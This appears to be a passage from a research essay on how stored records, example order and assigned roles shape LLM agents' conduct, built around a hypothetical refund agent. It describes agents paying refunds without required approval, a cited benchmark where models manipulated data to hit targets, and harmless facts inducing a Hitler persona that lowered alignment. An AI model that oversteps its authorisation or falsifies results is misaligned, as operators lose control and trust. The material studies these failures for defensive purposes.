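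Single steps are a shorter alternative to whole task histories. After the agent writes a thought, such as "I need to find the order number", software searches the stored records for similar thoughts. It then adds at most two short extracts to the end of the prompt, each containing the matching thought, the action taken, what happened, and usually the next step. The software replaces the extracts after each decision. They go at the end because language models tend to give more weight to recent text.

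These extracts generally improved performance at very little cost, though by less than full records did. Gupta and colleagues recommend combining the two, but their best results offer little support for this. Adding extracts to the best pair of full records left success unchanged at 65.8% on the standard tasks and changed it from 38.7% to 38.2% on a harder set. The extracts look most useful when full records are too expensive.

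Extracts also carry a risk for the refund agent that a coding or shopping benchmark wouldn't reveal. Suppose a colleague obtained a supervisor's approval, checked the address, and then paid a $340 refund. An extract that begins with the address check would show a large refund without approval, making it a bad example even though the full record is a good one. If the retailer uses extracts, each one that shows a payment should include the step in which the agent obtained approval.

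The harder tasks also give a little evidence about domain match, because they involved apps that appeared in none of the stored records. Replacing the fixed handwritten record with the best pair of records raised success from 33.6% to 38.7% on these tasks, compared with a gain of 15.2 points on the standard tasks. Records from other apps still helped, but much less. The harder tasks were also more complex, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of domain match alone.

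### Order and contradictory examples

Collections of past cases contain disagreements, for example because one colleague asked for approval and another didn't, or because a policy changed halfway through the year. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested what happens when a single example contradicts the rest. One task was to work out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stood for. Most of the examples might treat it as addition, and one as multiplication. The other task was to learn the meanings of invented words. Four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters did well on both tasks when the examples were consistent, and no better than chance without examples.

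One contradictory example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when the other seven of eight examples supported the correct rule. Among the arithmetic answers that changed from right to wrong, 81% of Qwen3-4B's and 71% of Llama-3.2-3B's followed the contradictory example's rule, so most of these errors weren't random.

If each example contributed equally to the log odds, one contradictory example would cancel one of the other seven, and the remaining six would usually be enough. The effect was often much larger, so a handful of bad records could do harm even when a retailer has more good ones. The "correct" rule in these artificial tasks was just the one most examples followed, so a lone good record might have a similarly large effect among bad ones. Unlike these models, the refund agent has written instructions and a prior against breaking them,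 and either could reduce the influence of a stray record.

Jiao and colleagues also moved the contradictory example through the sequence and found that it did more damage in some positions than in others, even though every example was equally informative. They traced part of this effect to attention heads, the components that control how much each part of the text influences another. Certain heads in the early and middle layers gave some positions more weight than others, while other heads in the late layers shifted support towards the minority rule. Switching off a small number of these heads improved accuracy by more than 10%.

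The pattern of weak positions varied between models and tasks, so deployers have no single safe order to copy. They would do better to run the same request several times, shuffling the examples each time. If the refund agent asks for approval with one order and pays without asking with another, the examples probably conflict, and rearranging them would only hide the problem.

### What happens when an agent stores its own examples

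The benchmark Gupta and colleagues used had automatic tests for every task, and a record entered the collection only if it passed. Most deployers lack such a reliable check on the cases their agents store.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied what this does over a long run of tasks. They used three agents with different jobs, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini:

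- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records. It worked through 2,392 questions, with four past cases in its context each time.
- AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take over the next three seconds. It handled 2,000 scenes with one past case each.
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic. It classified 1,200 samples with three past cases each.

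The agents started with 100, 180 and 100 stored records respectively. Xiong and colleagues then compared four rules for adding new ones. The agent could add nothing, add every finished task, add tasks that passed a coarse automatic check, or add only tasks that passed a strict check. The coarse check for EHRAgent was the agent's own signal that it had finished, while for the other two a language model judged the result. The strict check compared each result with the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The figures below are success rates, with the final number of stored records in brackets:

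| Rule for adding records | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Coarse check | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict check | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and the third did about the same. The strict check was best for all three. Compared with storing nothing new, the coarse check, an automatic judge, nearly doubled EHRAgent's success but made AgentDriver worse. AgentDriver's coarse judge checked only whether a path looked sensible, and it accepted many paths that were too far from the correct one.

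### Does the agent copy its records?

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to experience following. To test for it, they compared input similarity (between tasks) with output similarity (between responses). For EHRAgent, input similarity was the cosine similarity between the new question and the closest retrieved question, and output similarity was the score from a program that detects plagiarism in code. For CIC-IoT Agent, they based input similarity on measurements of the network traffic and output similarity on the wording of the answers.

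As the agents' memories grew, average input similarity and average output similarity rose together. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern in the driving task. This correlation doesn't by itself show that the agents were copying, because similar questions usually have similar correct answers. For example, even an agent with no memory should give nearly the same code to two clinicians who ask nearly the same thing.

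There is a further difficulty with AgentDriver. Xiong and colleagues give its output similarity as

exp(−γ‖v₁ − v₂‖²), with γ = 1

which is 1 when two paths are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. They describe v₁ as the predicted path and v₂ as the correct path, rather than the path in the retrieved record. If that description is accurate, the measure shows how well the agent drove and says little about what it copied.

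An experiment that changed the records themselves provides better evidence. For each rule, the researchers reran AgentDriver with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored paths with the correct ones. AgentDriver performed better with the corrected records from the start. The gap then widened under the rules that stored everything or used the coarse check, as errors accumulated. It narrowed under the strict check, and by the end of the run the agent's own records worked slightly better than the corrected ones. In a separate test, the researchers added random errors to AgentDriver's initial records and prevented it from storing new records. Its success rate dropped sharply within 500 tasks.

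These experiments kept the cases the same and changed only the stored answers, so they show that errors in the records caused errors in the agent's work. When the agent stores its own output, those errors can spread to later tasks. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

The study is evidence for the effect of task similarity, but it didn't vary the role. Each agent kept one job throughout and received records only from that job, and the researchers never changed the job title in a record while keeping the case the same. The results therefore can't show whether the refund agent would follow another refund agent's record more readily than a store manager's.

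### Removing old records

An agent's memory also needs a rule for deletion. Xiong and colleagues tested one rule that removed records the agent had rarely used recently, another that removed records whose use had led to poor results, and the two together. With the strict check in place, removing rarely used records cut EHRAgent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering its success rate. Removing records that had led to poor results raised the success rate from 38.9% to 42.7% for EHRAgent and from 63.3% to 67.7% for CIC-IoT Agent. With both rules, EHRAgent had a success rate of 42.9% and kept 248 records.

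Some of the deleted records weren't obviously wrong and closely resembled the new tasks, but they gave the agent little useful guidance because its output didn't resemble theirs. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. For example, a stored refund case might look identical to a new request except that the customer had a special warranty, so retrieving it wouldn't help the agent.

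The effect of deletion depends heavily on the judge. When the coarse check decided which results were poor, the same deletion rule lowered CIC-IoT Agent's success from 60.7% to 53.1% and AgentDriver's from 37.0% to 34.0%. An unreliable judge lets bad records in and also deletes good ones.

### One wrong refund, stored and repeated

Suppose the refund agent pays $340 for a broken coffee machine without approval. The customer thanks it, and the retailer's software stores the case as a success. A week later, someone asks for $310 for a broken toaster. The software retrieves the coffee machine case because the two requests are similar, and the agent again pays without approval. There are now two bad records, and the software may retrieve both for the next large request. Each bad record in the agent's context moves it closer to the crossover point, although the context can't contain more of them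 than the software retrieves at once.

A low overall error rate can hide this problem. Suppose a memory holds 1,000 refunds, 20 of them above $200, and 5 of those 20 lacked approval. Only 0.5% of the records are bad, and a random check of 50 would miss all five about three times in four. But if the search considers the amount, a new $340 request will mostly retrieve other large refunds. Four records drawn at random from those 20 would include at least one unapproved refund 72% of the time. To find the bad records, the retailer should review the large refunds separately.

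How fast the mistake spreads depends on how often the agent repeats it before someone removes the record. If the software retrieves a bad record for ten later requests and the agent copies it in two of them, memory will hold three bad records instead of one. A strict check on new records would keep the two copies out, but the original would remain and could cause more unapproved payments. The retailer therefore needs to check new records and remove old ones.

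The check has to test the right thing. A language model that checks only whether the customer was satisfied and the case was closed would approve all three records, much as AgentDriver's judge approved paths that merely looked sensible. A strict check is fairly simple for the refund agent, because software can compare the amount with the $200 limit and search the log for a supervisor's approval. The software doesn't need to judge the quality of the agent's work, and it can reject a record that fails before the agent sees it again.

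Xiong and colleagues' rule deletes a record with poor results only after the agent has used it at least five times, so that one unlucky result doesn't eliminate a useful example. That is sensible for classifying network traffic but too slow for the refund agent, which could make five more unapproved payments in the meantime. A record that breaks a clear rule should be deleted as soon as anyone notices it, along with any later records that copied it.

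A change of policy can also turn good records into bad ones. If the retailer lowers the limit from $200 to $100, every stored refund of $150 without approval becomes a bad example. Xiong and colleagues changed the mix of tasks over time by presenting groups of similar requests one after another, and their agents performed fairly well. However, the correct answer to each task stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly an agent would abandon an old rule. The retailer should store the date and the limit in force with each refund, so that it can remove outdated records on the day the policy changes.

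## Testing whether a match with the role makes examples more likely to be followed

The studies of stored records never varied the agent's role. Other studies have changed an agent's role without showing it demonstrations, or changed the labels on its peers without showing how those peers work. No published experiment appears to have varied both the role and the demonstrations in an agent that uses tools, although research on agents comes out so quickly that one may have been missed. So nobody yet knows whether a refund agent follows another refund agent's record more readily because they share a job. A retailer could test this with a simple experiment on its own agent.

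### Crossing two roles with two sets of records

The test needs two versions of one agent, identical except that one has "you are a refund agent" in its system prompt and the other has "you are a code-review agent". It also needs two sets of records, one showing refund agents at work and the other showing code reviewers. The experimenter gives each version one set at a time, followed by the same request for a $340 refund on a broken coffee machine, and counts how often the agent does what the records show. This is a factorial design because it tests every combination (called a cell) of the two factors, role and records.

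The test needs to give both sets of examples to both agents. Refund records might influence any agent more, whatever its role, because they resemble the request. The code-review agent's results show how much of the records' influence doesn't depend on a match with the role.

Some personas are also more persuasive than others to every listener. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, paired an agent that had a gender or race persona with an agent that had none. They generated the opening answers in advance so that only the persona changed. On average, the agent without a persona gave way 6.7 percentage points more often to the most trusted persona than to the least trusted. In debates about social and political claims, GPT-4o gave way to a White persona 66.4% of the time, at least 9.9 points less often than to a persona of any other race. If refund agents sound more trustworthy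 to a language model than code reviewers do, both versions of the agent will favour the refund agents' records, and only the crossed design will show that this isn't a match effect.

The refund records match the refund agent in both role and domain, so comparing the four cells can't separate the effects of the two. Adding a third set of records, with the same refund cases but a different job title, could separate them.

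### Keeping the final request the same

A code-review agent wouldn't normally handle refunds, so the request is artificial in half of the runs. Giving each agent a request from its own field would be more natural, but behaviour can change a lot with the setting, so nobody could tell whether a difference came from the match or from the setting.

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) placed twelve models in 40 simulated workplaces where a performance target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In two of the workplaces, the agents had nearly the same job of checking whether experimental data met a statistical threshold and then writing a report. They misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, compared with 4.5% when it was for renewing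 a grant from the US National Science Foundation.

Each figure comes from one scenario and at most 24 runs, two for each model, so 4.5% means one run out of 22. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the role may not be the cause, because the institution and the stakes also changed and the two scenarios weren't otherwise identical. There were also no demonstrations to follow, so the result doesn't show whether a match with the role makes them more likely to be followed. Still, the two rates are 3.7 units of log odds apart, and a difference that large between two final requests would hide any plausible effect of a match.

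The investigation games of Wang and colleagues also leave the question open. The story had far more effect than personality, but the job changed with the story. Two follow-up experiments on GPT-4o do show that a story is hard to override. In one, the researchers told agents to devote at least 60% of their actions to reading, talking or running tests. The instructed action became more common in eight of nine cases, but its share differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. In the other, the researchers replaced action names with codes such as ACTION_BETA, and talking rose from 31% to 52% of agents' actions in the disease story.

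An agent that reads about refunds may also behave differently from one that reads about software, even if none of the records demonstrate the behaviour being tested. The retailer can check for this by also running the test on a copy of each set of records with the behaviour removed. It can also repeat the whole test with a code change as the final request, to see whether the result holds only for refunds.

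### Choosing a behaviour to count

Skipped approvals are a poor first measure, even though they are what the retailer is worried about. In the benchmark of Li, Fung and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 misbehaved in none of its 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 62.8%. If a model skips approval in none of the four cells, the test can't show whether a match matters. Safety training might also have a stronger effect in one role than in the other, which would look like an effect of the match.

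A harmless marker avoids both problems. For example, in every record the person could file a copy of the case in a folder called "Maple" before closing it. The rules neither require nor forbid this, and an agent would hardly ever do it without having seen it. Filing a copy makes as much sense for a code change as for a refund. It is also a tool call, so software can count it from the log and nobody has to judge the agent's wording.

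Neither role line should mention filing or record-keeping, because a code-review agent described as "careful to document its work" might file copies whatever the records showed. Wang and colleagues found that a persona's effect carried over from one story to another mainly when its description named a concrete action. When they took a persona described as preferring "conversation" and "discussion" and replaced those words with abstract phrases about shared understanding, the average correlation between the persona's behaviour in different games fell from 0.22 to 0.01.

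The marker's weakness is that filing a copy is harmless, so an agent might pick up this habit from its colleagues and still ask a supervisor before paying $340. A clear result with the marker would justify a second test with unapproved payments, but it wouldn't show how that test would turn out.

Task success would be an even worse measure, because a role can change how well an agent works. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) gave three models 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession. The models did household tasks, shopped online, played a card game, ran operating-system commands and queried databases. The largest drop was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 to 45.0 when its persona was from Africa. The operating-system and database scores usually moved by only 2 to 5 points.

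Professions had no consistent effect. In the household tasks, GPT-4o-mini did worst as a labourer and DeepSeek-V3 improved as a doctor, while Qwen3 did best as a student and got worse as a developer. Some of these differences are probably noise. The household scores move in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 tasks, so a 4-point change may come from just two tasks. The experiment supports the claim that a role affects an agent's competence, but it included no demonstrations of how to do the tasks, so it can't show whether agents are more likely to follow examples that match their role.

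Cao and colleagues assigned each persona through an extra exchange in which the user announced the role and the assistant accepted it. The control, an agent without a persona, had no such exchange, so the exchange itself may have caused part of any drop. To avoid this problem in the refund test, the version without a role should have a neutral line of about the same length in its place, such as a sentence giving the retailer's opening hours. Comparing the other versions with this one shows whether a match makes records more influential or a mismatch makes them less so. Each version also needs some runs without records, to measure how often the agent files a copy by default.

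### Reading the result

Suppose that every agent sees the same number of records and files a copy of the refund case at these rates, which are invented:

| | Refund records | Code-review records |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 40% | 20% |
| Code-review agent | 30% | 20% |

The refund agent follows refund records 20 percentage points more often than code-review records. The code-review agent also follows refund records more often, by 10 points, presumably because they resemble the request. Only the remaining 10 points of the refund agent's increase could be due to a match between the records and its role.

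Percentage points can mislead, though, because the S-shaped curve is steeper in the middle. Odds are safer. For the refund agent, the odds of filing a copy are 0.67 with refund records and 0.25 with code-review records, a ratio of 2.67. For the code-review agent, the ratio is 1.71. Dividing 2.67 by 1.71 gives an odds ratio of about 1.56. In log odds, written L, the same calculation is

interaction = [L(40%) − L(20%)] − [L(30%) − L(20%)] = 0.98 − 0.54 = 0.44

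An interaction is how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. An interaction of zero would mean that the refund records had the same advantage in both roles.

The choice of scale can determine whether there appears to be a match effect. If the code-review agent filed copies 20% of the time with refund records and 10% with code-review records, and the refund agent did so 49% and 30% of the time, refund records would add 10 percentage points in the code-review role and 19 in the refund role, which looks like a match effect. But refund records would multiply the odds of filing by about 2.25 in both roles, so the interaction would be about zero on the odds scale. On that scale, the refund role would make filing more likely in general without giving refund records any extra weight.

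The formula of Bigelow and colleagues explains why the subtraction works. In that formula, a role that raises the prior adds the same amount to b in both cells of its row, and the amount cancels. With N records in every cell and the same α throughout, what remains is

interaction = N^(1−α) × [(γ_RR − γ_RC) − (γ_CR − γ_CC)]

where the first letter stands for the role, the second for the records, R for refund and C for code review. A crossed test can therefore separate heavier examples from a higher prior at a single number of records, which a test with one set of records can't do.

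This relies on the formula, so it is worth testing the formula with different numbers of records. If α is 0.5 and the interaction is 0.44 with 9 records, it should be about 0.88 with 36. An interaction that stayed at 0.44 would suggest that a match works in some other way. Perhaps recognizing that the records come from its colleagues affects the agent by a fixed amount, however many records there are.

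In the invented results, the two agents follow code-review records equally often. If matching the agent's role always made records more likely to be followed, the code-review agent should have followed them more often than the refund agent did. A retailer with these results could say only that refund records seem to work better on a refund agent. Code-review records may be so unlike the request that matching the role hardly matters. Repeating the test with a code change as the request would help test this explanation.

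### How many runs the test needs

An interaction is much harder to measure than a simple difference, because it combines the random error of four cells. If p is the rate in a cell and n the number of runs in each cell, the standard error is

SE = √[Σ 1 / (n·p·(1−p))]

where the sum runs over the four cells. With 200 runs per cell, the standard error is about 0.33. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction then runs from −0.20 to 1.08, so the odds ratio could be anything from 0.8 to 3.0. Even if the retailer observed exactly the rates in the table after 800 runs, it couldn't tell a match effect from chance. A test of this size would detect a true interaction of 0.44 only about 27% of the time.

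The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. That requires

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σ 1/(p·(1−p)) / 0.44² ≈ 860 runs per cell

or about 3,440 runs in all, before the controls and the other numbers of records. The controls can be smaller if they only have to show roughly where each role starts. A single curve fitted to all the numbers of records also makes use of every run, so testing four numbers of records doesn't require four times as many.

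The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. They wouldn't be if all 860 used the same six records, since the result might then depend on one unusually vivid case. Suppose the retailer instead writes 43 sets of records and runs each one 20 times. If runs that share a set have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of runs nearly doubles, rising by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05. Giving the same sets to both roles offsets part of this increase, because any effect a set has equally on both agents cancels out of the comparison. The retailer should also vary the order of the records, because the position of a single example made so much difference in Jiao and colleagues' experiments.

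The retailer also has to fix the number of runs in advance. If it keeps checking the results and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, it will often find a match effect that isn't there.

### Do models follow their own kind?

The best evidence for a match effect comes from experiments on conformity, in which a model sees other agents' answers before giving its own. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) based their experiments on a 1990 study of people. In that study, 32% went along with an obviously wrong answer when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when it came from their own group, and 8% when it came from another group.

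Soffer and colleagues gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine tasks, including comparing lines, recalling science and solving logic puzzles. Seven peers all gave the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often a model abandoned the answer it had given alone and adopted the peers' answer. Without any group labels, this happened 13.3% of the time. One sentence in the system prompt then assigned the model to a group, and each peer's answer carried a group label:

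| Groups | All peers from the model's own group | All peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The colours are the most informative case because they are arbitrary. When the researchers swapped them, so that the model belonged to Green, the results stayed within 1%. Like the second role in the refund test, the swap shows that the models were responding to the match and not to something about the word "Blue". The other two comparisons lack this check because the model was always an AI and the rival family was always GPT, so those results may instead reflect different opinions of humans or of GPT.

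These results support a match effect only indirectly, because they come from colours rather than jobs, and from seven answers to the current question rather than demonstrations of how to handle earlier cases. With the colours, conformity fell by 9.1 points for the other group and rose by only 3.1 for the model's own. If roles work the same way, the match effect may come mainly from agents discounting records from other jobs, which a comparison with the version without a role would test. An effect as large as the colour effect in both roles would probably be detectable with fewer than 100 runs per cell, so a small pilot is worthwhile before doing all 3,440 runs.

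Reasoning weakens the effect considerably. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, conformity without labels fell to 6.7%. It was 8.1% with the model's own group and 5.6% with the other group, neither significantly different from 6.7%. The colours still had a small effect, at 8.0% and 4.8%. This result comes closest to being evidence against a match effect in deployed agents, because an agent that writes a thought before each action is already reasoning to some extent. The retailer should run its test with the agent's usual reasoning switched on.

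Labels can also affect conformity without matching the model's role. When Soffer and colleagues described peers who gave wrong answers as "safety-aligned" and said nothing about the model's own standing, conformity rose to 19.6%. Peers without that credential lowered it to 6.2%. The people in the two sets of records should therefore have the same seniority and reputation, or the test will partly measure the effect of credentials.

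When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, adding one peer from the other group who answered correctly raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. By analogy, a retailer that tries to dilute a set of bad refund records with one good record from code review might make the bad records more influential. Nobody has tested this with demonstrations, and the effect disappeared when the models reasoned step by step.

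### Peers with a similar persona

An experiment by Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, comes closer to role match, because its personas describe whole people, including their occupations. The researchers took personas from a large synthetic collection and had a model write six variants of each, from "completely unrelated" to "almost same". An agent with the original persona answered a question alone. It then saw two peers with different answers, one with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona, and answered again. The analysis covered only agents that had been right the first time. The measure of favouritism was

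TC = P(adopts the similar peer's wrong answer) − P(adopts the dissimilar peer's wrong answer)

which is zero if the persona makes no difference. It was above zero for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, and it increased steadily with the gap in similarity between the two peers. The agents also accepted the same wrong answer more often from a similar peer than from a dissimilar one when they saw only one peer, so better arguments can't explain the difference. When the researchers removed the persona descriptions and kept the peers' opinions, favouritism fell to near zero.

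This supports a match effect more directly than the colours do, but the similarity covered age, interests and personality as well as work. An accountant might have followed another accountant because they shared a job, or because both were retired and liked gardening. Li, Liu and Feng found favouritism in the same direction when they gave both agents a gender or race persona. Their agents conformed more to a partner with the same persona, beyond the general differences in how much the models trusted each persona. The refund test needs the same comparison, but with jobs instead of gender and race, and a record instead of a partner's argument.

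Lei and colleagues also found that favouritism was stronger on harder material. Across 57 exam subjects, GPT-4o's favouritism correlated at −0.70 with its accuracy when it answered alone. A refund agent may therefore ignore its colleagues' habits when the $200 limit clearly applies but follow them when it is unclear whether the limit applies, such as when a customer returns two $150 items from one order. A test that uses only clear requests could miss this.

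In all these experiments, the label had no bearing on the answer, so following one's own group was a mistake. A refund agent has a better reason to give weight to refund records, because they show how its job works. An interaction in the refund test might therefore reflect a sensible inference about which records are relevant, so it would not prove that the agent is biased. The same inference would still lead the agent to make mistakes when the records are wrong.

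### Checking that the role has taken hold

A test that finds no interaction could mean that a match with the role doesn't matter. It could also mean that one line in the system prompt never made the agent behave much like a code reviewer, or that a few dozen refund records outweighed that line. The experimenter needs a way to tell these explanations apart.

The agent's wording may not reveal its role. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, gave models six occupational roles, including a mergers lawyer, a law professor and a cashier, and asked a judge model to guess the role from each answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the judge was right 94.4% of the time when the question came from the role's own field, but only 26.4% of the time when it came from another field. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. A code-review agent dealing with a coffee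 machine is also outside its field. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, found that assigned personalities were harder to tell apart in a refund dispute than in small talk.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues looked for the role in the model's activations instead. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the other roles' fields. For each question, the researchers recorded the activations under the role prompt and subtracted those under the default prompt, which removes most of what the question itself contributes. They dropped answers that a judge found incoherent or insufficiently in role, and gave more weight to those most clearly in role. They then averaged the two kinds of question equally:

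v = 0.5·v_in + 0.5·v_out

The result is a role vector, a direction in the activations that marks the role. Without the equal weights, the 75 questions from other fields would dominate the vector.

The researchers extracted each vector 30 times to test its reliability. Every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. The lawyer and the law professor, who share a subject, were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 degrees apart in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors built only from questions inside the role's field also resembled those built only from questions outside it. In Qwen, their average cosine similarity was 0.79 for the same role and 0.37 for different roles. So the role was usually detectable in the activations even where the text barely showed it.

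For the refund test, a researcher could build one vector for the refund agent and another for the code-review agent. They could then record each agent's activations just before it acts on the coffee machine request, and subtract the activations of the version without a role that saw the same records and request. If the agent has adopted its assigned role, the difference should be closer to that role's vector than to the other one. Comparing the activations of the version without a role before and after it reads the refund records would show whether the records alone push the model towards a refund agent's persona.

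Researchers should use this check to help interpret the result, not to exclude runs. The records may themselves weaken a role, so excluding runs where the role was weak would leave a different mix of agents in each cell and could create or hide an interaction.

Nobody appears to have used role vectors on an agent with tools or with long records in its context. A more basic limit is that a vector can show that a model represents its role without showing that the role affects what the model does. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues added a role's vector to Qwen's activations without any role prompt, the share of coherent answers fully in role rose from 9.3% to 32.0%. In Llama, the largest gain was 7 points, although its vectors had passed the same reliability tests.

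The method also requires access to activations, which a retailer doesn't have if it rents its model from an AI company. The retailer can still ask each version of the agent a few questions from that version's field, where a role is easiest to recognise. It should ask them both before and after the agent reads the records, and again late in a long task, because prompted roles faded somewhat over 30 turns of conversation in both Qwen and Llama.

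## Checking whether examples change an agent's manner or its conduct

An agent may answer questions as a refund agent would but still decide refunds the same way it would without the role. The retailer therefore has to measure the agent's manner, including who it says it is, separately from its conduct, meaning what it does with the $340 refund.

### Why a role can change the voice but not the decision

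Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, compared manner and conduct in fiction. They stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and had six language models play the characters from that point. In the resulting stories, characters made 3,846 choices with consequences. For each choice, the researchers removed the persona, leaving only the character's name, location and memories, and had the model choose again. A judge model rated both choices on a five-step scale, with giving way at one end and using force, theft or deception at the other.

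In about three cases out of four, the choice made without the persona already fell within the range the persona called for. The persona changed the outcome in fewer than one case in five. Yet the characters could still answer questions about their personas, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 in interviews about their knowledge, relationships and traits. A character's interview score didn't predict how much its persona affected its choices.

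Zhang and colleagues describe a choice as the product of two factors:

π(a | p, h) ∝ q(a | p, h) × w(a | h)

Here π is the probability of action a, given the persona p and the story so far h. The factor q is how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w is how willing the model is to take it under any persona. The formula is a way of organising the measurements and is not meant to describe what happens inside the model, but it explains how an agent's voice and its decisions can vary separately.

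Suppose a careless persona multiplies the odds of a breezy greeting and the odds of an unapproved payment by ten. If the odds of a breezy greeting are 1 to 2 without the persona, they become 5 to 1. If the odds of an unapproved payment are 1 to 1,000, they become 1 to 100. Most greetings are then breezy, but hardly any payments are unapproved, because the model was much less likely to skip approval in the first place.

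The models were usually more cautious than their characters, but when a persona called for crossing a line, characters played by five of the six models did so about four times in five. The stories involved no real money, so these models might be more careful with actual payments.

Personality tests show a similar gap between how models describe themselves and how they act. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), an agreeable persona made models describe themselves as more agreeable but did not consistently change their behaviour. *ActTraitBench* (2026) reports that in 12 of 14 models, decisions matched the assigned traits less closely than self-descriptions did.

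A customer-service agent can give a reasonable reply while skipping a required step. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a business customer who turns down an extension after an outage and asks for a refund. The policy requires the agent to offer a service credit first. The paper tested three ways of organising the agent and its policy, and the records included this offer in 20, 14 and 20 of 30 trials each.

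### Harmless facts that bring in a whole persona

Someone assigned the persona in those experiments, but examples can also introduce one that nobody has named, as Berczi, Kim and colleagues showed in the first of two studies from 2026. They gave models short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace, his daily habits and the music he liked. Each fact was harmless, and none identified him on its own. The researchers then asked the models who they were, and separately asked them unrelated questions to see whether their values had changed. They varied the number of facts and, for each number, collected 100 answers of each kind, which GPT-4o-mini judged.

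Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler at about six facts and did so nearly every time by fifteen. The curve had the S shape that the belief dynamics formula predicts. The model's alignment score, which rates from 0 to 100 how well its answers fit the values expected of an assistant, fell over the same range and reached 20 to 30 with 32 facts. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80.

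How far Llama's score fell is uncertain. In a later comparison in the same write-up, it fell from about 92 to 53 on the five main questions and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. The second drop was smaller partly because scores on many of the questions about AI and society hardly changed.

Copying alone can't easily explain these results, since none of the examples contained a harmful opinion. The model seems to have inferred a character from the details and then answered as that character would. These results are the best evidence so far for the persona selection account of in-context examples, although they cover answers to questions and not actions with tools.

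The effect also depends on whether the model can infer a character from the examples. Examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no persona, even with as many as 90. The researchers suggest that the examples have to point to a coherent character who appears widely in the model's training data. The results for US presidents fit that explanation: with 32 example facts, the model gave answers related to the right president 40% to 60% of the time.

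Six facts is a poor general estimate of the crossover point. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used the same method on Llama with 15 other historical personas. On average, the model adopted the identity 10.4% of the time with six facts and 50.4% with 32. That average combines rates of 80% to 100% for the more famous figures with rates of zero for obscure ones.

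A few personal details about colleagues probably won't give the retailer's agent a new persona, because no refund agent is as well known as Hitler. Records of unapproved payments, however, show the conduct itself. They might also suggest a familiar type, such as the employee who doesn't care about rules, but nobody appears to have tested whether a type can give an agent a persona as effectively as a famous individual can.

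### When examples work only with a matching tag

Another experiment in the first study is directly relevant to matching. The researchers mixed equal numbers of two kinds of example. One kind gave facts about Hitler between a start marker and an end marker. The other had no markers and showed an ordinary assistant explaining, for instance, that an AI has no birthplace.

When the final question carried the same markers, the model identified as Hitler nearly 100% of the time. Without them, it stayed closer to the ordinary assistant. The researchers then moved the markers to the ordinary answers, and the pattern reversed. The context held both kinds of example throughout, so which kind the model followed depended largely on which kind the question matched.

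If job titles worked like these tags, the refund agent would follow records headed "refund agent" and mostly ignore those headed "code reviewer". But a tag differs from a role in ways that could make its effect much stronger:

- The tag separated two kinds of behaviour perfectly, so the examples themselves taught the model what the tag meant. The refund agent's records may all come from refund agents, in which case the title distinguishes nothing.
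- The tag had no meaning outside the experiment. A job title brings expectations from training, and the model may already associate refund agents with checking limits.
- The tag appeared on the request itself. A role usually appears once, in the system prompt, and stays there whatever the customer asks.

A closer test would mix records in which refund agents skip approval with records in which store managers ask for it, then assign the agent one title or the other. The title would predict the behaviour in these records, as the tag did. If the agent's conduct changed with its title, the retailer would know that a role can affect which of the conflicting examples an agent follows. It still wouldn't know whether a role makes an agent more likely to follow examples that all agree.

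A related experiment suggests that matching could matter for corrections too. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to take on the Hitler persona only when the tag was present, and with the tag it did so 60% of the time. Ordinary assistant answers in the context removed the persona completely if they carried the tag, but raised the rate to 72% if they didn't. This persona came from training, so the result may not hold for one that comes from examples alone. But like the conformity experiments, the result gives a reason to doubt that careful records from code review would correct careless ones from refunds.

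### Measuring adoption and values separately

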